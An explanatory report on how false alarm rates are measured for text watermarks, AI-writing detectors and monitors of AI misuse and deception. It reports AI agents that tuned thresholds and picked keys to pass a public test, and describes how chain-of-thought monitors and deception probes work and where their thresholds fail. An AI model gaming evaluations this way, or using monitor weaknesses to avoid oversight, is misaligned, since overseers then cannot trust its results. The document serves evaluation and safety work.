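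One scheme that passed combined a watermark test with a style classifier. It later flagged 31% of unmarked chatbot replies at a nominal false alarm rate of 1%. The agent had split that 1% between the two parts, allowing 0.2% for the watermark test and 0.8% for the classifier. It had trained the classifier to tell the agent's marked output from 2,500 human texts and set the threshold on another 2,500. The resulting false alarm rate was plausible for human writing, but the classifier had learned to recognise AI writing in general. The check didn't expose this because it included no unmarked AI writing.

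The agent behind another scheme, MeridianMark, fitted the detector's threshold to the test. The detector rescaled every p-value below 0.0066 to lie below 0.001. If the original p-values were exact, it would flag 0.66% of unmarked texts at a nominal false alarm rate of 0.1%. The agent chose 0.0066 because the fifth-smallest p-value among the public human texts was 0.0069, so only four of those texts fell below the cutoff. It disclosed in its submission that this left a margin of one text, but there is no reason to expect that margin to hold on new texts.

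Agents could also choose the key, and one picked the key with the best detection rate on the public evaluation texts. With that key, the scheme caught every paraphrased text, but with fresh keys the worst detection rate was 92%. A developer could similarly try many keys on a test set and report the false alarm rate for the key with the fewest flags, but that rate would not hold on new texts.

The researchers responded by testing submissions on private keys and private texts, including unmarked chatbot replies. None of the four early schemes they re-examined passed. Human developers face the same temptation and need the same protection. The final false alarm rate has to be measured on texts that nobody has consulted before, not on those used to choose a threshold, a key or a method for handling repeats.

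### How many texts a claim needs

Suppose a detector flags none of n unmarked texts. The true false alarm rate may still be above zero. If it is p, and the texts are independent, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Any higher rate would have produced at least one flag more than 95% of the time.

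| Unmarked texts with no flags | 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 6,791 | 0.044%, or about 1 in 2,300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Arabi and colleagues found no false alarms in 500 unmarked texts and give an upper limit of 0.74% on the false alarm rate. They used a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on the upper side. A one-sided 95% limit would be 0.6%. Under either method, finding no false alarms in 500 texts cannot support a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000, let alone one in a million.

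With one flag, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, which is 0.07% for 6,791 texts. With three flags, it rises to about 7.8/n. A developer who wants to measure the rate, not just show that it lies below a limit, needs more data. About 100 false alarms give a standard error of 10% of the rate. Collecting that many takes about 10,000 texts if the true rate is 1%, and about 100 million if it is one in a million.

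These numbers apply when the test texts are independent and come from the population on which the detector will be used. Five hundred answers to the same exam question share phrases, so they may score high or low together and provide less information than 500 unrelated texts. A thousand passages cut from one long book have a similar problem. Testing three million English news stories would reveal little about the false alarm rate for Swahili homework, because the two kinds of text come from different populations.

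Scoring the same texts under more keys shows how the results vary from key to key, but it does not add new kinds of writing. If none of ten randomly drawn keys has an excessive false alarm rate, as many as 26% of all keys could still have one, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that at most 5% of keys have an excessive rate takes 59 random keys without a single failure. A developer who has already chosen a key can instead test that key on enough text.

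The largest published tests are too small to confirm false alarm rates near one in a million. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens and report that its p-values were well calibrated. They needed a large test because the p-values are approximate. The detector gives more weight to tokens where the model had more choice, and the exact distribution of the weighted sum is awkward to compute, so they replace it with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. At a nominal rate of 1 in 10,000, a million passages should give about 100 false alarms, which is enough for a good comparison. At a nominal rate of one in a million, they should give one, and a count of zero, one or two would be unsurprising even if the true rate were twice the nominal one.

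### When a proof can replace the count

Fernandez and colleagues say that their corrected tests control false alarms even at rates below one in a million. Their million results are too few to establish this alone, because at such rates they would be expected to contain fewer than one false alarm. The claim therefore depends on the exact formula. The count at higher rates supports the claim indirectly, by showing that the formula's assumptions held on the texts they tried.

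This is a proper use of a proof if the deployed detector meets the proof's conditions, including the removal of repeats and the independence of text and key. The p-value must come from an exact formula or an upper bound on the tail. The developer must also have drawn the key at random, without trying it out on text first. A claim about the key in use still needs the correction for unlucky keys or a test with that key.

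A developer can also calculate how often the hash function will give two contexts the same seed (a collision), which an ideal one would never do. Gloaguen and colleagues examined the hash functions that the agents used. One gives every context of up to two tokens its own seed. Another has 64-bit outputs, so the chance that any two of n contexts collide is at most n²/2⁶⁵, which is negligible for any single document. A third produces 32-bit seeds, so collisions become likely after about 65,000 different contexts, but the chance of even one collision in a 256-token passage is only about 8 in a million.

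A detector can also produce a valid p-value for a single text without a formula for the text's score. It scores the text under the real key and under many randomly drawn decoy keys, then ranks the scores. If the text is unrelated to all the keys, the real key is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. Repeated phrases don't invalidate the p-value, because they affect the scores under every key in the same way. The watermark half of the scheme with the faulty classifier used this method with 1,023 decoys, so the smallest p-value it could give was 1 in 1,024. Reaching one in a million takes 999,999 decoys, which requires more computing time but no additional text. MeridianMark tried to avoid this extra computation by fitting a curve to 1,024 decoy scores and reading very small p-values off the curve, but those p-values again rely on an approximation in the tail.

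Even with a sound proof, a developer should run a moderately sized test at a loose threshold, because the proof does not cover programming errors. With 10,000 varied texts and a nominal rate of 1%, a correct detector with an exact formula should flag roughly 80 to 120. A wrong formula or a forgotten step often produces a count well outside this range. The test should include the most repetitive documents the detector will be used on, because a mistake in handling repeats affects those most.

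Where the proof's assumptions fail on real text, only a count of false alarms on unmarked text can support the claimed rate. Janas and colleagues describe a second detector, which reads a point from every position in the text so that it can find the mark after someone has inserted or deleted words. They set its threshold for a nominal 1% false alarm rate, using the same formula that gave too low a threshold for their first detector. They have not yet measured the second detector's false alarms on unmarked text, so its 1% is still only a design target.

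## Measuring false alarms in detectors that judge by writing style

A detector that judges by writing style has no key, so the only way to measure its false alarm rate is to count how many human texts it flags. The best tools of 2025 and 2026 falsely flag about 1% or less of human texts that are a few hundred words or longer. In one well-known 2023 test, the detectors flagged most of the essays by non-native English speakers.

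### How style becomes a score

The simplest style-based detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the detector averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Language models mostly generate likely words, so their text tends to get a higher average than human text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested this log-likelihood score on passages of 200 tokens. Human passages averaged −3.46 and AI passages −3.00, but the standard deviation was above 0.4 in both groups, so the scores overlapped heavily. With a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector caught 36% of the AI passages. Binoculars, a stronger method that compares how predictable a text is under two related models, caught 59%.

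Other detectors are classifiers that learn from texts labelled "human" or "AI". In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) started with 38 measurable features, such as the share of distinct words, the reading ease and how far a compression program can shrink the text, and kept the 30 most useful. Their classifier reached an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 0.97 out of 1 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another. Classifiers trained on one benchmark did much worse on the other, and the features that mattered most differed between the two.

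The human texts in the first benchmark came largely from fiction and from authors who were disguising their style, while those in the second came from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and WikiHow. A classifier can do well on either benchmark by learning what that benchmark's human texts look like, in which case its false alarm rate on other kinds of writing could be almost anything.

### Setting a threshold by ranking

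Conformal calibration is a way to set the threshold that works for any score, good or bad. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, applied it to AI text detection. The developer collects m human texts that played no part in building the detector, scores them, and gives each new text the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration texts that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

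The detector flags the text if p is at or below the target false alarm rate. With 1,000 calibration texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

The argument for this rule resembles the one for decoy watermark keys, with human texts in place of the decoys. If a human also wrote the new text and it comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10/1,001, or just under 1%. This argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the new text and the calibration texts does not change the joint probability of their scores. The scores need not follow a bell curve or any other known distribution. A 1% target requires at least 99 calibration texts, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 1%.

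The 1% false alarm rate is an average over two random draws, one of the new text and one of the calibration set, but a developer draws the calibration set only once. If the ten highest scores in that set happen to be unusually low, the threshold is too low, and the detector flags too many people for as long as it stays in use.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) give the exact distribution of the resulting false alarm rate in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. If the threshold is the k-th highest of m calibration scores, the rate follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution. For 1,000 calibration texts and a 1% target, this is Beta(10, 991), which has a mean of 1%. Under this distribution, 95% of calibration sets give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, about 46% give a rate above 1%, and about 7% give a rate above 1.5%. Zhu and colleagues describe the guarantee as a limit on the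 share of future human texts that the detector will misclassify, but that claim is too strong for any single calibration set.

Janga and Zhan simulated the same problem with 200 calibration sets of each size. The simulated writers never change, so all the differences in the table come from random variation between the calibration sets.

| Calibration texts | False alarm rates obtained at a 1% target (middle 95%) |
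|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 200 | 0.09% to 2.40% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% |

Suppose a university checks 50,000 human-written essays with a detector calibrated on 1,000 texts. It might expect 500 false alarms but get 850 if, by chance, the calibration texts produced a threshold that flags too many essays. The detector applies the same threshold to every essay, so checking more essays does not average out the error.

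As with counts of false alarms, the relative spread depends mainly on how many texts score above the threshold. A developer with a target of one in a million would need about ten million calibration texts to match the relative precision that 1,000 texts give for a target of 1%.

A developer who wants more than a guarantee about the average false alarm rate can choose a stricter threshold. If the threshold is the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores, the false alarm rate averages 0.5%, and the chance that it exceeds 1% is only about 3%. Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that covers all thresholds at once. With 1,000 texts and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. Both methods make the detector miss more AI text.

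### When the new texts are of another kind

A larger calibration set does not help if the new texts differ from those in it. Even a change in length can be enough. Many detectors average a score over tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. If human writing has the same mean score at every length, a threshold set at length n₀ gives the following false alarm rate at length n:

rate = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

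Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the z-score for the nominal rate. A nominal 1% false alarm rate rises to 5.0% on texts half as long and 12.2% on texts a quarter as long.

Janga and Zhan compared this prediction with real passages from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews. They set a threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on passages of 200 tokens and applied it to shorter ones. Binoculars falsely flagged 16.7% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29.4% at ten. The log-likelihood detector flagged only 1.0% at ten tokens, because the average human score fell from −3.46 to −5.48. The opening words of a passage are probably hard for the language model to predict, which makes any short text look more human. Short texts can therefore produce more or fewer false alarms, depending on the detector.

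Giving each length its own threshold solved this problem. Over 300 random divisions of the data, the average false alarm rate was between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector and length. But the calibration set still mixed three kinds of writing. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector, with its threshold calibrated on the mixture, flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. A conformal guarantee applies to the calibration population as a whole, not to each group within it. To protect each group, the developer needs a separate calibration set for each, and each guarantee is subject to the same uncertainty from the size of its set.

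Janga and Zhan also withhold a verdict at any length where the detector catches too few AI texts. When they required a detection rate of 80%, no detector qualified at any length up to 200 tokens.

### What Turnitin states

Turnitin sets its thresholds on a far larger collection. Its detector gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, based on the sentence and the text around it, and counts the sentence as AI-written if the score passes a threshold. The document's score is the percentage of sentences counted as AI-written. The detector leaves out lists, references, tables and code, and it does not process English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose.

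Some of these rules followed complaints about false alarms in 2023. Higher Ed Dive reported that Turnitin had found more false alarms when its detector marked less than 20% of a document, but had not disclosed the rate. Turnitin then started showing an asterisk for such documents, raised the minimum length from 150 words to 300, and changed how it combines the sentences at the beginning and end of a document. It now withholds the percentage and highlighting for any score from 1% to 19%.

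The company still states a false alarm rate below 1% for whole documents. Before every release, it runs the detector on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT and adjusts the model if the results require it. The papers are therefore partly a calibration set, but there are enough of them to make sampling error small. At a rate of 1%, the detector would flag about 7,000 papers, and the 95% interval would run from 0.98% to 1.02%. The larger uncertainty is whether today's students write in a style similar to that of those papers.

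Turnitin's false alarm rates for single sentences (around 4%) and for whole documents can't be derived from each other, because the document rate concerns only essays that contain no AI writing. Chechitelli explains that false highlights are more common in documents that mix human and AI writing, and that 54% of them are right next to actual AI writing. If the detector falsely flagged 4% of the sentences in a human essay, each independently, an essay of 50 sentences would reach the 20% mark only about once in 40,000 times. But neighbouring sentences share a writer, a subject and part of the text that the model processes, so false flags probably cluster. Only a count of whole documents can give the document rate, and for Turnitin the available count is the company's own. The independent tests described below covered other products.

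### Independent tests from 2023 to 2026

The most widely cited independent test is by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English exam, in a 2023 study. According to Schnell, the average false alarm rate was 61.3%. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91. Liang and colleagues attributed much of the problem to predictable writing, since people writing in a second language may rely on a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions. When they had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged only 11.6% on average, even though the essays now contained some AI writing.

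The result shows how badly the detectors of that time could fail, but it came from a small sample from a single exam. Schnell contrasts it with detectors that Jiang and colleagues built specifically for essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. Those detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers.

The best current tools do much better than those of 2023. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. They also had four AI models write a counterpart to each passage.

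| Genre (human passages) | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels (1,000) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53.2% |
| Résumés (192) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69.1% |
| News (300) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 77.8% |
| Blogs (200) | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 64.9% |
| Amazon reviews (200) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% |
| Restaurant reviews (100) | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 51.8% |

Pangram had low false alarm rates while missing at most 2% of AI text in any genre. When the researchers capped the false alarm rate at 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector that met the cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

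The test conditions favoured the detectors. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated the same human and AI passages they used to test the detectors. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, so a customer who uses one threshold for everything may see different false alarm rates. The human passages also came from public collections, which detector makers could have used for training. Some samples were small. By the 3/n rule, no false alarms in 192 résumés is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%.

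A test on private documents avoids the training problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) draws on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with about five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants in 2020 and 2021 wrote their essays before ChatGPT existed, and the 2022 deadline fell one day after its release, so the researchers treated all essays from these three years as human. GPTZero labelled between 0.1% and 0.3% of them "AI" with high confidence, depending on the year. Pangram labelled at most 0.1% "AI".

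Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false alarms were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. This is encouraging after the TOEFL result, but the comparison could miss a moderate difference between groups. Only 1,580 applicants reported a language test score over the study's six years, and at false alarm rates this low, only a handful of those who applied before ChatGPT would be flagged.

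### Why some open detectors flag almost everything

Much higher rates still appear in recent research. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 openly available detectors on documents by non-native writers from an English editing service. On the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, false alarm rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a detector based on word ranks. Four detectors had rates below 1%, three were between 16% and 26%, and six were above 88%.

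Much of this range comes from the choice of threshold. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without checking where human writing falls on that scale. Log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of the documents under this rule, but the same kind of score had a false alarm rate of about 5% when Janga and Zhan set the threshold using human text. A rate near 100% therefore shows that 0.5 is the wrong threshold for that score and that kind of writing, not that the score is useless. A rate of 0.0% doesn't prove that a detector is good either, because the study included no AI-written texts and so couldn't measure how many of them a detector would miss.

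The service kept a copy of each document from before and after a native speaker edited it, so the researchers could compare two styles with the same author and content. Company rules forbade the editors from using AI to rewrite. The effect of editing on false alarms depended on the detector. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false alarm rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%, though a second table in the paper puts MAGE's drop at 13 percentage points.

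### How the counting rule changes the rate

GPTZero and Pangram label documents "AI", "human" or, if they seem to contain both kinds of writing, "mixed". GPTZero also reports a confidence level. The user has to decide which results count as a flag. Isley and colleagues tried several rules on the essays from 2020 to 2022, and the table gives the lowest and highest false alarm rate over the three years.

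| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

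Counting "mixed" as AI raises Pangram's false alarm rate more than tenfold. If the programme had investigated every applicant with at least one flagged essay, it would have investigated 11.9% of 2022 applicants under this rule, compared with 0.5% under the stricter one. Isley and colleagues chose the strict rules for their main analysis after seeing these figures, because only those two rules kept the average rate per applicant below 1%. A seller's false alarm rate for the "AI" label does not cover people whose essays are labelled "mixed".

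Before the final scoring, the researchers removed headers and essay questions that applicants had left in their documents. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays across all six years, or 2.7%, including 865 that went from AI to not AI.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether AI-polished text counts as innocent. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts of academic articles from 2013 to 2015, and neither detector flagged any. After the researchers had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, improve the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64.4% and GPTZero 37.6%. These flags are correct if the rules forbid AI rewriting, but if the rules allow it, Pangram's false alarm rate for people who use this help is 64.4% instead of zero. The researchers asked Gemini for more than grammar correction, so lighter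 help might cause fewer flags.

### Writing from after ChatGPT

All the low false alarm rates above come from old texts. Karr and colleagues also ran the detectors on 336 published abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero 8.9%. Nobody knows which of these authors used AI, so these figures are not false alarm rates.

Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent abstracts in chemistry, compared with 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across disciplines, but neither detector flagged any of their 152 older abstracts from theology and political science. If the ordinary style of these fields set off the detectors, they should have flagged some of these older abstracts too. Since 2015, either many authors in these fields have started using AI, or their own prose has come to resemble AI writing.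 Only the second would produce false alarms, and we can't tell from the flags alone which has happened.

### Whether diverse writers make false alarms unavoidable

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that improving detectors cannot remove the problem. Some students naturally write much like AI, and a detector that sees only one text by an unknown student cannot tell their writing from AI text.

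The argument uses the total variation distance between two sources of text. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so for any writer

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI texts and a student's writing is at a distance of 0.05 from AI writing. The detector must then falsely flag at least 75% of the student's own texts. If 10% of students are this close to AI, the average false alarm rate is at least 10% × 75%, or 7.5%, even if the detector never flags anyone else. At a university with 10,000 students, that would be about 750 false alarms if each student handed in one text.

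A stricter promise further limits how many AI texts the detector can catch. If the university wants a false alarm rate of at most 1% for every student, and the student whose writing is closest to AI text is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI texts.

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on how many students write that much like AI. Garland says that nobody has measured this and that his numbers are only an illustration. He still considers an overlap of 5% to 20% plausible at diverse universities, partly because of the 61.3% false alarm rate in the TOEFL study. That inference is weak, because a poor detector can flag writing that a better one recognises as human. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, RoBERTa flagged 53% of the passages from novels and Pangram flagged none.

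Pangram flagged none of the 306 older, human-written academic abstracts and caught 97.4% of the new ones that Gemini wrote from the same articles. If a tenth of the human authors had been within 0.05 of Gemini's writing, Pangram would have had to flag at least 9.2% of the human abstracts, or about 28. Because it flagged none, an overlap of that size is ruled out for these abstracts and this model. In Garland's terms, the bound is vacuous where a classifier easily separates a group's writing from AI writing.

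An average rate doesn't show whether the detector repeatedly flags the same few people. The admissions essays offer some evidence on this, because each applicant wrote about five. In 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of the essays "AI" or "mixed". About 13% of applicants would have had at least one flagged essay if the flags had fallen at random, compared with about 2.8% if the same applicants had been flagged every time. The actual share was 11.9%, and the other two years show a similar pattern. Most of these false alarms therefore affected different people, with only slight signs that some writers are more prone to them. There could still be a rare applicant whose style always resembles AI writing.

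Garland's argument is stronger when the text can't vary much. A human and an AI model may write the same ten-word answer, and no detector can then identify which of them wrote it. Garland expects more overlap on tightly constrained tasks, such as a 500-word summary of an assigned article, than on personal reflections. AI models may also start to write more like people, so a separation measured against Gemini 3 Flash may not hold for its successors.

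Garland recommends that universities run the detector on texts known to be written by humans and count the flags, separately for each group of students and each type of task, instead of trying to estimate the overlap. If a detector flags none of 300 such essays from one group, the false alarm rate for that group is probably below 1%. Supervised exams can provide recent human writing for this test, although people write differently under time limits than they do at home.

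## Measuring false alarms in monitors of AI misbehaviour

Companies that run AI models use monitors to flag users who seem to want dangerous help and models that seem to cheat or deceive. In published figures from real use, the share of sessions flagged ranges from less than 0.01% to almost 5%. These rates count correct flags and false alarms together, because nobody knows for certain which sessions were innocent. A detector of ChatGPT's writing can be tested on essays from 2015, which ChatGPT cannot have written, but there is no past period from which all chatbot requests are known to be harmless.

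A flag rate still sets a ceiling on the false alarm rate:

false alarm rate ≤ flag rate / (1 − base rate)

If a monitor flags 0.05% of requests and misuse is rare, nearly all requests are benign, so the false alarm rate (the share of benign requests that are flagged) is at most about 0.05%. It is lower if some of the flags are correct.

### Classifiers that screen for misuse

A misuse classifier is an AI model that looks for forbidden content in users' requests and the answers to them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which guards against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The developers write a "constitution" that defines permitted and forbidden content, generate synthetic examples from it, and train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. They also use large pools of benign text to reduce false alarms.

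*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors, most of which read each answer together with the request. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat may contain some real attempts at misuse, so even this nominal 0.1% is a flag rate rather than a false alarm rate.

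| System | Nominal flag rate on WildChat | Flag rate on Anthropic's production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.1% (larger one alone) | 0.036% |

All three systems flagged a smaller share of traffic in production than on WildChat. This is reassuring for the average customer and suggests that less of Anthropic's traffic resembles the forbidden topics.

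In the final system, a probe that needs little compute scores every exchange (a request and its answer) and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic had reported 0.38% for its first classifiers, so the rate appears to have fallen more than sevenfold. But the researchers' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%. Much of the fall may therefore come from different thresholds, training or traffic rather than the new design.

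An average false alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. When the thresholds for the probe and the separate classifiers were set to flag the same share of WildChat, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often.

Claude Fable 5 is a more extreme case. Anthropic launched it in 2026 with classifiers that, by design, blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, a switch Anthropic calls a fallback. Early Anthropic data, cited in Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News*, showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In an unsigned test on the website seconds0, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 benign exam questions (36%). They blocked all of the high-school biology questions, 73% of the virology questions and none of the mathematics questions. The test was small, but its results are consistent with Anthropic's description of the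 launch settings. A biology teacher could therefore have had nearly every question blocked, even though fewer than 5% of sessions overall had a fallback.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This does not mean that total fallbacks fell from 5% of sessions to 0.75%, because the model's classifiers for other topics, such as cybersecurity, also cause fallbacks.

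The announcement also shows how much a measured false alarm rate depends on the definition of a false alarm. Anthropic counts a flag as false only if the content is outside the classifier's scope. The scope includes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks as a precaution. It also includes virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. Blocking an innocent vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus therefore does not count as a false alarm.

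### Models that read another model's reasoning and actions

Many current models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second language model can read this reasoning and any actions the first model took, and judge whether something is wrong. Such a monitor often gives a verdict or a severity level instead of a fine-grained score, so the developer controls the false alarm rate mainly through the monitor's instructions and the severity level that triggers an alert. The developer then checks this rate on conversations that people or other models have labelled.

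OpenAI published figures for such a monitor in its GPT-5 system card (2025), a safety report released with the model. The monitor looked for deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. On conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older model, and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On a separate internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision) and that it caught 84% of the deceptive cases (its recall).

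OpenAI did not give a false alarm rate. It follows from the other two figures only if the base rate in the test set is known:

false alarm rate = detection rate × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

| Share of test conversations that were deceptive | False alarm rate implied by 81% precision and 84% recall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19.7% |
| 20% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 0.4% |

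OpenAI did not state this share either. The upper part of the table cannot apply to real use, because a monitor that flags 2.1% of all responses cannot be flagging 20% of the honest ones. If the precision was also 81% in real use, about 0.4% of gpt-5-thinking's responses were false alarms. Test sets often contain a larger share of deception than real traffic. If this one did, the true figure is higher and could approach the maximum of about 2.1%.

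OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its staff use. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and editing files, and a trajectory is the full record of those steps. The monitor reviews each session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers (IT Brief UK, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). Ellis reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) that the monitor analysed tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none led to an alert at the highest level.

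Even if there were only ten million trajectories, just one in 10,000 raised a moderate alert, so the false alarm rate at that level can be no higher. For the highest level, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in 3.3 million, provided the trajectories are independent. Real traffic can therefore support a claimed false alarm rate near one in a million, while few laboratory tests are large enough to do so. However, a monitor that could not raise the highest alert at all would have the same record.

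By October, OpenAI had arranged its monitoring in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. Suppose that the probes in such a chain flag 5% of innocent sessions, the reviewer forwards 2% of those, and the investigative agent forwards 10% of the sessions it receives. The final false alarm rate is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 10,000 innocent sessions.

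The reviewer's 2% false alarm rate must be measured on innocent sessions that the probes have already flagged, because a harmless security test that sets off the probes may also look suspicious to the reviewer. If the reviewer escalates 2% of ordinary innocent sessions but 20% of those the probes have flagged, the final false alarm rate is one in 1,000.

### Probes that read internal activations

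As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Developers find the weights by comparing activations from examples with and without the behaviour they want to detect. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

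Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a well-known deception probe in 2025. Its developers trained the probe on true and false statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, according to *Did you lie?* (2026). The probe averages its score over the tokens of an answer, excluding the reasoning. The threshold is set so that the probe flags 1% of the model's answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that have little to do with deception.

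*Did you lie?* tested this probe on 31 models, with a dataset that covers many motives for lying. The median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that the probe does not flag, was 0.84. That could mean a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 69%, or a false alarm rate of 20% and a detection rate of 88%. The nominal 1% false alarm rate does not show which is closer, because it applies to answers to Alpaca prompts, not to honest answers in situations that tempt a model to lie. Training the probe on more varied examples did not help overall. Scores rose for some models and fell for others, and the median was 0.81.

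*AgentDecept* (2026) used a threshold closer to the intended use. It tested probes on agents working with tools under pressure and set the threshold using neutral turns, in which the agent did nothing deceptive. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the probes read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the recorded trajectories. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one 97.9% of the time. The probe detected 56.8% of the trajectories that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so a probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate when the false alarm rate is very low.

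Both are research probes, so they have no production rates to compare with their nominal ones. Anthropic's misuse probe has run on production traffic, but the published 0.05% rate is for the whole system, not the probe alone.

### Why a threshold may not carry over

A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat may flag a very different share of agent sessions, which contain code, error messages and long tool outputs. Suppose that scores for harmless activity follow a normal distribution and that agent work raises their average by half a standard deviation. A nominal false alarm rate of 1% then becomes 3.4%, and a nominal rate of 0.1% becomes 0.48%, which is a larger relative error. If agent work lowers the average instead, the monitor raises fewer false alarms than stated but also misses more misbehaviour.

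OpenAI's experience suggests that long sessions need their own tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring it. The problem there was missed misbehaviour, but a calibration set of short sessions can be just as unrepresentative for measuring false alarms.

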